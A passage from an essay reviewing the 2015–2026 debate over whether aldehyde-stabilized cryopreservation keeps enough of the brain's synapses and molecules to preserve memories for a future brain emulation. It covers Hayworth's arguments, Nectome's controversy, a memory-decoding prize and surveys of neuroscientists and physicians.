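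The same gap appears when the foundation discusses changing synapses, adapting dendrites and brainstem chemicals. The authors "see no reason why" future models could not account for all of these if they turn out to matter, but they offer no evidence here. Their answer works better for some items than for others. The brainstem chemicals rise and fall every day in everyone, so a model could probably use typical values. But how changeable a synapse is depends on its own history, so typical values would lose what Miller thought was important.

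The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Michael Buice made a more useful suggestion in a review of the Blue Brain work, which the foundation cited. They proposed an "imitation game", in which a simulation succeeds if it responds to an experimenter as the living tissue does. Researchers could add or remove a detail, such as the random opening of individual ion channels, and see whether the responses change. This would test part of the argument about how much detail a simulation needs. The foundation admitted that passing such a test for electrical activity would not settle how much detail memories need.

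The reply ended with the question of how much of yourself you would need to keep. Suppose you kept all your memories, but your perineuronal nets, meshes around neurons that may regulate how easily synapses change, were replaced with "species average" ones. Or suppose that losing the chemical marks that regulate your genes erased a tenth of the personality differences between you and an identical twin. Would enough of you remain? The foundation thought each person should decide.

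Many dying people might well accept the bargain, but Miller's theory suggests that they might not keep their old memories. If a synapse's history protects an old memory, and the emulation replaces that history with an average, the person might wake up with the memory and lose it as soon as they started learning again. The foundation treated the changeability of synapses as a matter of learning style, separate from stored knowledge, whereas Miller thought that stored knowledge depends on it.

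### How much brain there is to map

Hayworth wants images at a resolution of 10 nanometres, because at that scale people can trace the brain's connections unambiguously. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 litres, or 1.2 × 10^24 cubic nanometres. Each image point covers a cube of 1,000 cubic nanometres, so a complete scan would contain about 1.2 × 10^21 points. At one byte per point, that is 1.2 billion terabytes.

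In his December 2015 reply to another sceptic, Hayworth estimated that 3,000 of the fastest electron microscopes, which scan with 91 beams at once, could image a human brain in ten years. To finish in that time, about 3.2 × 10^8 seconds, each machine would have to record about 1.3 billion points per second without stopping, or some 14 million per beam. That is about 1,300 cubic micrometres per second, at least ten times the rate of electron microscopes in ordinary use, which cover something like 10 to 100. Hayworth called it "laughable" to propose starting such a project at the time, but thought the estimate showed that the task was not impossible.

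The brain would also have to be divided among the machines without losing tissue at the cuts. Hayworth had shown how to slice resin-embedded brain into slabs 20 micrometres thick, image them separately and join the images with almost no loss. Shawn Mikula and Winfried Denk had worked out how to stain and embed a whole mouse brain for the same purpose.

Mapping has since advanced much faster than Miller's essay suggested. The piece of tissue he discussed, which contained 1,700 synapses, had a volume of about 1,500 cubic micrometres. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium, a group of mostly American laboratories, published a reconstruction of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with roughly half a billion synapses. That is nearly 700,000 times the volume of the earlier piece, and a human brain is about 1.2 million times larger than the MICrONS sample. On a logarithmic scale, the field covered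 almost half the distance from the earlier piece to a whole human brain in ten years.

This somewhat overstates the field's progress. Software did most of the tracing in the cubic millimetre, and people have checked only a small share of the neurons in it. Jain and Lichtman (2026) also point out that a neuron can have thousands of partners, often far away, so a small cube cuts off many of the connections that matter.

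Whole brains are harder to map. According to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*, researchers took over a decade to map the fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and finished in 2024. The McGovern Institute at MIT says the work took six years, with hundreds of scientists and a worldwide community of volunteers and experts correcting the software's mistakes. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as the fly, and the institute reports estimates that mapping its brain will take another 10 to 15 years. A human has over 1,000 times as many neurons as a mouse. Miller's "centuries" now looks rather pessimistic for the mapping alone, but "decades" seems like the minimum.

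Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* lists three requirements for emulating a human brain: recordings of brain activity, a reconstruction of the wiring, and digital models that use both. A preserved brain has no activity to record, so researchers would have to infer whatever was special about its activity from its structure, starting with the strength of its synapses.

### Reading strength from size

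Many synapses sit on dendritic spines, small knobs on the receiving neuron, and larger spines generally have stronger synapses. In the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Dendritic Spines, Memory, and Brain Preservation*, Smart drew on 2015 work by Tom Bartol and colleagues at the Salk Institute. In electron microscope images of rat hippocampus, Bartol's group found cases where one axon, a neuron's outgoing branch, had made two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses had received the same signals and sat on the same cell, so they should have ended up equally strong. Their spine heads were nearly identical in size, although sizes varied enormously across the tissue. The group calculated that a synapse can have at least 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits of information. In 2024, Samavat and colleagues applied a different statistical method to such pairs and counted 24 sizes.

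Smart wrote that this would let a human brain store as much as a petabyte. At 4.7 bits each, 100 trillion synapses would store about 59 terabytes, so a petabyte would require many more synapses. More importantly, Bartol's group measured only the sizes of synapses and took the link between size and strength from earlier research. Their result shows how precisely the brain controls size, not how well size predicts strength.

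Holler, Köstinger and colleagues tested the link between a synapse's size and its strength in *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, published in 2021. They recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, measuring how much a signal in one cell changed the voltage in the other, and then used an electron microscope to find the synapses between the same two cells. Strength increased linearly with size. The synapses also had an average of at least 2.7 sites for releasing their signalling chemical, more than in the simplest models. This is very good evidence for Hayworth's view, although it comes from one type of connection in one part of the mouse brain.

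There is also evidence that synapse size matters for memory. Hayworth cited an experiment in which Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues engineered mice to make a light-sensitive protein only in spines that had recently grown. After the mice learned a motor task, a flash of light shrank those spines, and the mice became worse at the task relative to a control task. So the enlarged synapses were needed for what the mice had learned. However, the researchers already knew what the mice had learned and didn't have to work it out from the spines.

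These results answer Hendricks's claim that a synapse's presence reveals little or nothing about how it works. They do much less to answer Miller's objection, because he had already granted that a connectome might supply average synaptic strengths. Answering him would require showing that images also reveal how a synapse's strength varies from one signal to the next and how easily learning can change it.

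A spine's shape might give a clue to the second of these. About 65% of spines in the adult human hippocampus and cortex are thin and about 25% are mushroom-shaped, according to Smart's summary of Bourne and Harris (2007). Bourne and Harris proposed that the mushroom spines hold stable long-term memories. If so, a microscopist could tell from the shape of the spines that some synapses resist change more than others. But this would only sort synapses into a few classes, and Miller's theories require finer distinctions.

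How to account for variation from signal to signal depends a lot on how alike synapses are. SelfAwarePatterns had gathered from neuroscientists that synapses of the same type work roughly the same way, but admitted that this might be "hopelessly naive". If it is true, experiments on other brains could supply the missing numbers, as Hayworth expects. If every synapse has its own settings, the information has to come from the molecules in the preserved brain.

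### What glutaraldehyde holds in place

The foundation responded to the molecular problem by arguing that fixation can hold everything in place within minutes of death. Bechand explains in *Glutaraldehyde and reduction techniques for immunolabeling* that the fixative glutaraldehyde is a chain of five carbon atoms with a reactive group at each end. It ties proteins together into a mesh, which also traps large molecules such as DNA and much of the RNA.

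Fixation preserves proteins best because they have many places where the fixative can attach. Some small molecules also have such a place, including glutamate and GABA, the brain's main signalling chemicals, so fixation can hold some of them near their original positions. Ions such as sodium and calcium have none and drift away. Myers listed ion concentrations among what an upload would need, but living neurons constantly reset them, so losing a momentary value probably matters little.

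Lipids, the fatty molecules that make up much of a cell's membrane, are more worrying because glutaraldehyde mostly fails to bond them, so later processing can wash them out. Andrew McKenzie, a researcher at Apex Neuroscience in Oregon and the lead author of the review *Fluid preservation in brain banking* (2024), thinks the proteins left behind would probably still show where a membrane had been. He is less sure about how particular lipids affect the proteins among them. A lipid can change how an ion channel behaves, and biologists know much less about lipids than about proteins.

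The Brain Preservation Foundation's *How much protein structure loss is there following glutaraldehyde crosslinking?* discusses whether crosslinking bends the remaining proteins so badly that nobody could infer their original form. It cites SWITCH, a method that Murray and colleagues published in December 2015 and that also relies on glutaraldehyde. Murray's group stained the same piece of tissue with antibodies more than 20 times, which shows that many proteins stayed recognisable. But an antibody can bind to an ion channel without showing whether the channel was easy or hard to open.

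Chemical tags on proteins, such as phosphate groups, are a further uncertainty. Enzymes add and remove phosphate groups within seconds, which helps control the strength of a synapse. Even if fixation preserves the tags, their state after minutes of anaesthesia or dying may differ from their usual one. Tags that disappear so quickly can't themselves be a lifelong memory, but they could make the lasting features harder to read.

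Miller said that the methods of the time probably couldn't preserve enough. He was too pessimistic about proteins, his main example, but he may yet prove right about their states. The foundation had good grounds for saying that fixation stops molecules from moving, but it had not shown that the fixed molecules still retain everything that matters about a synapse.

### The Twitter debate and McKenzie's argument

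Miller and Hayworth argued about this again on Twitter "a few years" after the essay, according to *The cryopreservation debate*, an undated blog post by someone whom Miller's papers had influenced in graduate school. In the post's brief summary, Hayworth argued that people can probably preserve brains well enough to read the numbers, positions and configurations of many important large molecules, at least in theory. That is a broader claim than the one he had made to Hendricks, which was about the structural connectome. The blogger thought much of the disagreement came from intuitions about how much detail a simulation needs, and doubted that future people would bother to revive the dead.

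In the other written account of the exchange, McKenzie recalls Miller claiming that particular features of the brain would not survive preservation. McKenzie replies that the information in a feature is not necessarily lost with it, because a future scientist may be able to infer the feature from something else in the tissue.

If a procedure destroys a protein at a synapse, surviving RNA might still show which proteins had been there, because neurons make many of their proteins locally from RNA sent to the synapse. Similarly, Bast and colleagues (2022) predicted which odour receptor a smell neuron used from the activity of its other genes, after removing the receptor's own RNA from the data. In another case, fixation had shrunk the space between cells to 8% of the volume, and Kinney and colleagues (2013) used a computer to restore it in the images to the roughly 20% found in life.

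The principle is sound. The information is still there, however damaged the tissue looks, if only one original brain could have ended up in the state that the scientist finds. If two different brains could have, no future technology can tell which one it was. But nobody knows how to tell which case applies to a given brain.

McKenzie admits that this allows wishful thinking and even swindling, because people can claim that future scientists will work backwards from any amount of damage. He also describes mistakenly giving a plate of cells 1,000 times the intended dose of a chemical during his doctoral work. By the next morning their membranes had broken into pieces, and he can't imagine how anyone could have computed their original shapes.

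The argument therefore needs a limit, which experiments could set. A laboratory could record how changeable some synapses are in living tissue, preserve the tissue, and ask another group to recover those measurements from what remains. Until someone does that, inference is only a reason not to assume that every lost molecule rules out revival. McKenzie himself thinks any revival would almost certainly require a map of molecules across the whole brain, and that cell shapes and other visible structure are unlikely to be enough. This puts him closer to Miller than to Hayworth's position in 2015.

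## 2016 to 2026: Hayworth's challenge to his colleagues and their answers

On 25 September 2015, nine days after answering Hendricks, Hayworth watched an attempt at the prize at 21st Century Medicine's laboratory in California. He and Michael Shermer, an adviser to the foundation, saw Robert McIntyre's team carry out ASC on a live rabbit. The brain spent one night in the freezer, and Hayworth followed the tissue through every later step.

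The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images* describes the inspection. Hayworth imaged three small blocks in three dimensions, two from the cortex and one from the striatum, a deeper region involved in learning habits and skills. All three came from one slice near the middle of the brain. The foundation also published two-dimensional survey images of two slices, covering the cortex, hippocampus, thalamus and basal ganglia.

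McIntyre and his co-author Gregory Fahy won the $26,735 small-mammal prize in February 2016, narrowly beating a team led by Shawn Mikula at the Max Planck Institute of Neurobiology. They won the remaining $80,000 in March 2018 for preserving a pig's brain. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain* called this the first way to keep a large mammal's connectome intact for centuries. It added that the foundation did not support offering the method to human patients, because one laboratory demonstration is weak evidence of quality control in a hospital.

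The images are good evidence that wiring and synapse shapes survive the procedure. Hayworth founded the prize, watched the rabbit experiment and took the most important pictures himself. That isn't ideal, but the foundation put the data online for anyone to check. More importantly, nobody tested whether a memory survived. The usual stains also don't reveal most of the molecules that worried Hendricks and Miller. The animals were healthy and alive when the fixative reached their brains, which is rarely true of people who die.

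Hayworth took that last problem seriously. In an opinion piece written in his own name, *The prize win is a vindication of the idea of cryonics* (Hayworth, 2016), he answered "a steadfast NO" to whether cryonics companies should start selling ASC. He wanted other laboratories to repeat the result first. He then wanted a medical team to test the method on animals in the same condition as dying or recently dead patients, publish the results, and run a hospital trial that checked every brain with scans and biopsies.

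Jordan Sparks, commenting below the piece, couldn't see how such a trial would work. Clinical trials measure safety and efficacy, but ASC kills the patient at once, and nobody can measure efficacy without reviving someone. Hayworth's trial would instead measure the quality of preservation, which is useful only if the preserved structure contains the person. Another commenter, Dennis Kowalski, thought dying people had nothing to gain by waiting for a better option, and said cryonics, like bad CPR, was better than nothing.

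### "We understand enough"

By early 2018 Hayworth thought the time had come to develop ASC for patients, though not yet to sell it. He made the case at length in *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self* (2018). Much of the paper is a story about a man with Alzheimer's disease who chooses ASC in 2032 and wakes as an upload in 2098. At first he can't recall his past, and roses are the wrong colour. Technicians adjust the emulation until everything matches his memories.

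Hayworth included this scene to show that a person's memories could be used to check the emulation. But this would only catch errors that the memories don't share. If the scan had got both the man's colour vision and his memory of roses wrong in the same way, he would report no problem.

According to Hayworth, the main objection he heard from colleagues was that we understand almost nothing about the brain, so nobody can say what uploading would take. He replied: "We understand enough to know what needs to be preserved." His evidence is that four quite different memory systems seem to store information in the same way:

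- The hippocampus quickly learns particular episodes and facts.
- The striatum learns sequences of actions, guided by reward.
- The cortex gradually learns general knowledge and how to recognise things.
- The amygdala learns which situations to fear or want.

In the leading models of all four, learning strengthens or weakens synapses that use the signalling chemical glutamate and sit on dendritic spines. Since a spine's size is a good indicator of its synapse's strength, Hayworth expects a structural connectome to supply most of what an emulation needs. The remaining settings, such as the number of ion channels, would come from his side experiments. He thinks modest errors in these settings would do little harm, because many models of cortical memory use networks that settle into the same pattern even when individual cells are slightly off.

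This is a stronger argument than anything in his 2015 letter, because it gives a reason to expect one preservation method to work for many kinds of memory. But the list leaves out the cerebellum, which helps to time and coordinate movement. Hayworth later conceded in *Aspirational Neuroscience Prize* that it should "certainly be listed". The exception he mentions in a footnote to the 2018 paper is also found in the cerebellum. Johansson and colleagues (2014) trained Purkinje cells, which are large neurons in the ferret cerebellum, to pause at a learned time after a signal. The timing seemed to come from inside the cell rather than from the pattern of signals reaching it.

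Hayworth answers by falling back on a molecularly annotated connectome. If some memories depend on a neuron's own ion channels, future technicians can label those channels before scanning, because ASC keeps the proteins in place. He admits that labelling them throughout a whole brain is the most speculative step up to that point in his story. The fallback also makes his position harder to refute, since he can treat a memory missing from the structural connectome as a reason to make a better map.

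On personal identity, Hayworth stopped accusing doubters of vitalism and again treated the question as a matter of opinion. He argued that a doctor who rejects uploading over personal identity has no right to impose that opinion on a dying patient who accepts uploading.

### Who has to prove what

The paper ends with a challenge to critics: if ASC loses crucial information that nobody could infer from what remains, they should make that argument now, and if they can't, scientists and doctors should immediately begin turning ASC into a regulated medical procedure. The month before, in his *Letter of support for Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreservation*, Hayworth called withholding the option from patients who want it "profoundly unethical and immoral".

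It is fair to ask critics who say that preservation destroys memories what it destroys, and "the brain is very complicated" isn't an answer. Hendricks and Miller had each raised a specific objection in 2015. ASC would probably hold the worm receptor Hendricks mentioned in place. Miller's point was about how changeable a synapse is, and nobody has shown whether fixed tissue reveals that.

But the second half of the demand asks too much. To show that a missing detail can never be inferred, a critic would have to know the limits of a science that doesn't exist yet. And if the critics fail, hospitals are supposed to start developing a procedure that kills people, even though the people proposing a treatment are normally expected to show that it works.

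Hayworth had applied the normal rule in 2016. In a footnote to his opinion piece, he allowed that the older cryonics method might only squash the brain's circuits too badly for today's microscopes to follow, rather than destroy them. A cryonics company could have asked him to prove that future scientists would never untangle them. He remained "profoundly skeptical" because the companies had no good evidence. By that standard, he has given enough evidence for his claims about the wiring but not yet for his claims about memory.

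The literature he relied on was less settled than his quotations suggest. He quoted *What is memory?*, a 2016 review in which Mu-ming Poo and others described a general consensus that lasting changes in synaptic strength are a primary mechanism of memory. The review opens, however, by calling the mechanism of memory "one of the great unsolved problems of biology". In *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (2019), Abraham, Jones and Glanzman found that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, but that conclusive evidence was still missing.

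None of this makes it wrong to let a dying adult gamble on ASC, because the patient has little to lose and the standard for a last resort can be low. Hayworth's argument is a much better case for that freedom than for the view that the science supports him.

### Nectome

The debate that Hayworth wanted began almost at once, but it was mostly about Nectome, a company McIntyre had co-founded to develop ASC commercially. On 13 March 2018, the day the foundation announced the pig prize, MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is "100 percent fatal"* reported that Nectome hoped to connect terminally ill people to a heart-lung machine and embalm them alive under anaesthesia. Nectome had no service to sell yet, but 25 people had each paid a refundable $10,000 to join a waiting list, including Sam Altman, then a leader of the start-up programme funding the company.

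Nectome had also tried its procedure on the brain of an elderly woman in Portland, Oregon, starting two and a half hours after her death. McIntyre called it one of the best-preserved human brains ever, although the delay had damaged it.

Hendricks was angrier than in 2015. He called it "comically arrogant" to burden future generations with our brain banks, and described the people involved as "cartoon bad guys". This objection is different from his earlier one. It would apply even if preservation worked perfectly, so it can't be refuted with electron microscope images. Its strength depends on the cost of storage and on whether anyone in the future wants the brains, and Hendricks gave no figures.

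Hayworth was also uneasy about Nectome and wanted it to publish its protocol in a medical journal before selling anything, so that doctors and ethicists could discuss it. He said McIntyre was walking "a very fine line" by taking deposits and "may have already crossed it", since the company could appear to be enticing people into suicide.

All the experts Live Science contacted for *You Should Be Very Skeptical of Nectome's Deadly 'Mind-Uploading Service'* thought the plan was ridiculous. On 2 April, Quartz reported, MIT announced that it would end its part in a research grant it shared with Nectome. Edward Boyden's laboratory had been using the money to combine Nectome's chemistry with a method that swells brain tissue to make its details easier to see.

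The MIT Media Lab gave two scientific reasons in its statement. The first was that nobody knows exactly which molecules a method must preserve to keep a memory, or therefore whether any method preserves enough. The second was that consciousness can't be measured, so there would be no way to tell whether a simulated brain was conscious.

The first reason directly contradicts Hayworth's claim that we know enough to say what needs preserving, but it doesn't meet his challenge, because MIT named no molecule that ASC loses. MIT declined to accept the burden of proof, and was entitled to on the evidence available in 2018. The second reason is a good objection to promising anyone that they will wake up, but not to storing a brain, since the question can be left open for as long as the brain is preserved.

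The next day McIntyre told Live Science that the company had never given embalming fluid to "a living animal or human" and did not plan to. This could be true only of Nectome itself, because McIntyre had led the rabbit experiment at 21st Century Medicine.

The following January, the health news site STAT published Begley (2019), *After ghoulish allegations, a brain-preservation company seeks redemption*. In it, Richard Brown, a neuroscientist at Dalhousie University whose work McIntyre had cited in his own support, said, "It is not possible to find memory in dead neurons." Nobody disputes that a dead neuron can't remember anything. But if Brown meant that death erases every trace of what the neuron had learned, he was wrong, because researchers routinely see the enlarged spines of strengthened synapses in tissue fixed with glutaraldehyde.

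Alan Jasanoff, a neuroscientist at MIT, thought there was "a decent chance" that a method like McIntyre's could preserve most of what matters for memory, but he doubted that anyone could work out what it meant. Hayworth told Begley that the chances of revival were "slim but not zero". That sounds much less confident than his 2018 paper, where he wrote that ASC was "almost certainly" preserving the vast majority of the information that makes a person unique. The two statements are compatible, because revival also requires someone to read the information, build the emulation and want to run it. Still, a patient deciding whether to die by ASC would first need to be told that the chances of revival are slim.

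### A prize for reading a memory

Hayworth's most useful answer to his critics was to propose an experiment. He designed the Aspirational Neuroscience Prize, which the foundation would manage, to reward research on how brains store memories and how to preserve and map them. He planned four $25,000 awards a year for ten years. He admitted in the proposal that the existing evidence was "nowhere near sufficient" to prove that cell shapes and synapse sizes are what must be preserved. Ultimately, he hoped to reward someone who could decode a simple memory, such as a mouse's fear of a particular sound, from images of its preserved brain alone.

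By December 2025 Aspirational Neuroscience, the community of researchers that Hayworth runs, was offering a $100,000 prize for decoding one "non-trivial" memory from a static map of synaptic connections, and nobody had won it. The prize puts part of the burden of proof on the people who think the information is in the map, where it belongs. The Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 227 Decoding Memories* (2025) features a panel of experts that the group gathered to discuss how someone might decode such a memory.

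One candidate is the zebra finch, a songbird that learns a single song. Michał Januszewski, who works on automated brain mapping at Google, thought it would already be interesting to learn from a bird's brain how many syllables its song has and how long each one lasts. Such a result would be easy to check, since researchers could record the song before preserving the bird. Another panellist wanted the decoder to tell different memories apart, ideally several songs in one bird, and not just show that an animal had learned something.

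The panel also discussed how far away this is. People still have to correct the maps that software produces, which is extremely slow. Brains also differ for reasons unrelated to learning, and imaging errors add more differences. A panellist with experience of the fruit fly map guessed that researchers would struggle to read out any memory even from a complete mouse connectome. Andrew Payne of E11 Bio, a nonprofit that develops mapping tools, was more hopeful. His group had just shown how to locate 24 proteins and trace the shapes of neurons in the same sample, which gives roughly the kind of annotated map that Hayworth had fallen back on in 2018.

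A win would be the first direct evidence that a dead brain's structure reveals what a particular animal had learned. It would not show that anyone can upload a mind, since reading the number of syllables in a bird's song falls far short of simulating the bird's brain. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the information might be missing or the researchers might not yet know how to read it.

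### What neuroscientists and doctors think

Hayworth had claimed that most of his field agreed with him about how memory works. A survey conducted from August to October 2024 tested this claim. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, wrote to researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory and to people listed in the booklets of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. They received 312 responses, 33 from the first group and 279 from the second, and 230 people finished all the required questions.

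| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details? | 70.5% agreed |
| Could someone, in principle, read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain, including its molecules? | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| How likely is it that a brain successfully preserved by ASC keeps enough to decode at least some long-term memories? | median 41% |
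| How likely is it that a preserved brain could yield an emulation with the original's memories, using activity recordings only from other members of the species? | median 40% |
| The same, with recordings from that individual before preservation | median 62% |

The first row supports Hayworth, but the second shows that people agree much less about what follows from it. The median answer was 41%, but answers clustered around 75% and 10%, so a typical neuroscientist may be fairly confident one way or the other.

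Most respondents also thought that extracting a memory would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. This fits a molecularly annotated connectome better than the purely structural one that Hayworth defended in 2015. It is in some tension with the view of the 70.5% who had played down molecular details, but a person could consistently hold both views because a synapse's strength depends partly on its receptors.

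The median respondent gave even odds of an emulated worm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. That is close to Hayworth's forecast and much sooner than Miller's. The memory specialists' median estimate for ASC was 30%, against 50% for the conference group, but there were so few specialists that the difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers who ran the survey are not neutral. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote a book arguing for brain preservation, subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*. Emil Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, and McKenzie is the preservation researcher who argued with Miller online. They took the sensible precaution of describing the survey in the invitation as being about the neuroscience of memory, without mentioning preservation. But only 12.1% of the specialists and 7.3% of the conference group replied, and nobody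 knows what the rest think. The questions also assumed that ASC had gone perfectly.

In October 2025 a group including Zeleznikow-Johnston put similar questions to 334 US physicians, 150 of them in primary care. The physicians gave a median probability of 25.5% that preservation under ideal conditions could keep enough information for future revival. On a separate question, 27.9% of them found revival plausible and 47.0% found it implausible.

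Doctors were more willing to help with preservation than to believe it would work. Among them, 70.7% supported giving dying patients drugs against blood clots to improve preservation. When a patient has chosen both preservation and medical assistance in dying, 44.3% supported starting preservation before the heart stops and 28.8% opposed it. The Medical Republic's *Groovy baby* (2026) notes that starting before cardiac arrest isn't legal for humans anywhere, and that the researchers declared links to preservation organisations. Zeleznikow-Johnston told The Medical Republic that doctors who had thought about the subject tended to be more receptive. Doctors more familiar with preservation gave higher estimates of its chance of working, but people who like the idea are also more likely to read about it.

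Both sides had claimed to speak for neuroscience, so it was worth using surveys to check whether a consensus exists. But surveys like these can't establish whether a preserved brain contains its memories, because most physicians have no special knowledge of how memory works, and the neuroscientists were guessing about an experiment that nobody has done. Some said so, and one comment described an answer as "wild speculation".

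### The predictions of 2015

In its reply to Miller, the foundation predicted that the next decade, which ended in October 2025, would bring validated ways of preserving human brains and validated models of how simple animals store memories.

The first prediction came partly true. In *Less Dead*, Nectome announced a method of preserving a whole human body and brain. It said the method can preserve every synapse and keep the remains stable in the cold for hundreds of years. In *Nectome*, Harms describes flying to Oregon to investigate the company and buying two preservations at an early price of as little as $20,000, which he called a theoretical 92% discount. He thought the procedure was probably much better than what other organisations offer, but warned of severe uncertainties, including whether the company would survive.

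People can now buy something close to what Hayworth had in mind. In 2016, though, he asked for independent replication and a published hospital trial with every brain inspected, and an announcement by the seller and a visit from a customer don't meet that standard. Nectome says that, according to current neuroscience, its method preserves enough detail to keep long-term memories, but the neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 were much less sure about ASC, even when told to assume it had worked.

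The second prediction failed. Models of the worm now predict much of how its neurons respond to one another, but not what an individual worm has learned. The Transmitter's *What makes memories last* describes researchers who still disagree about whether memories stay in stable synapses or in patterns of activity that drift from cell to cell. Zeleznikow-Johnston and his colleagues compare memory research with genetics, where biologists know that each group of three DNA letters specifies a part of a protein. Memory researchers have not agreed on an equivalent rule.
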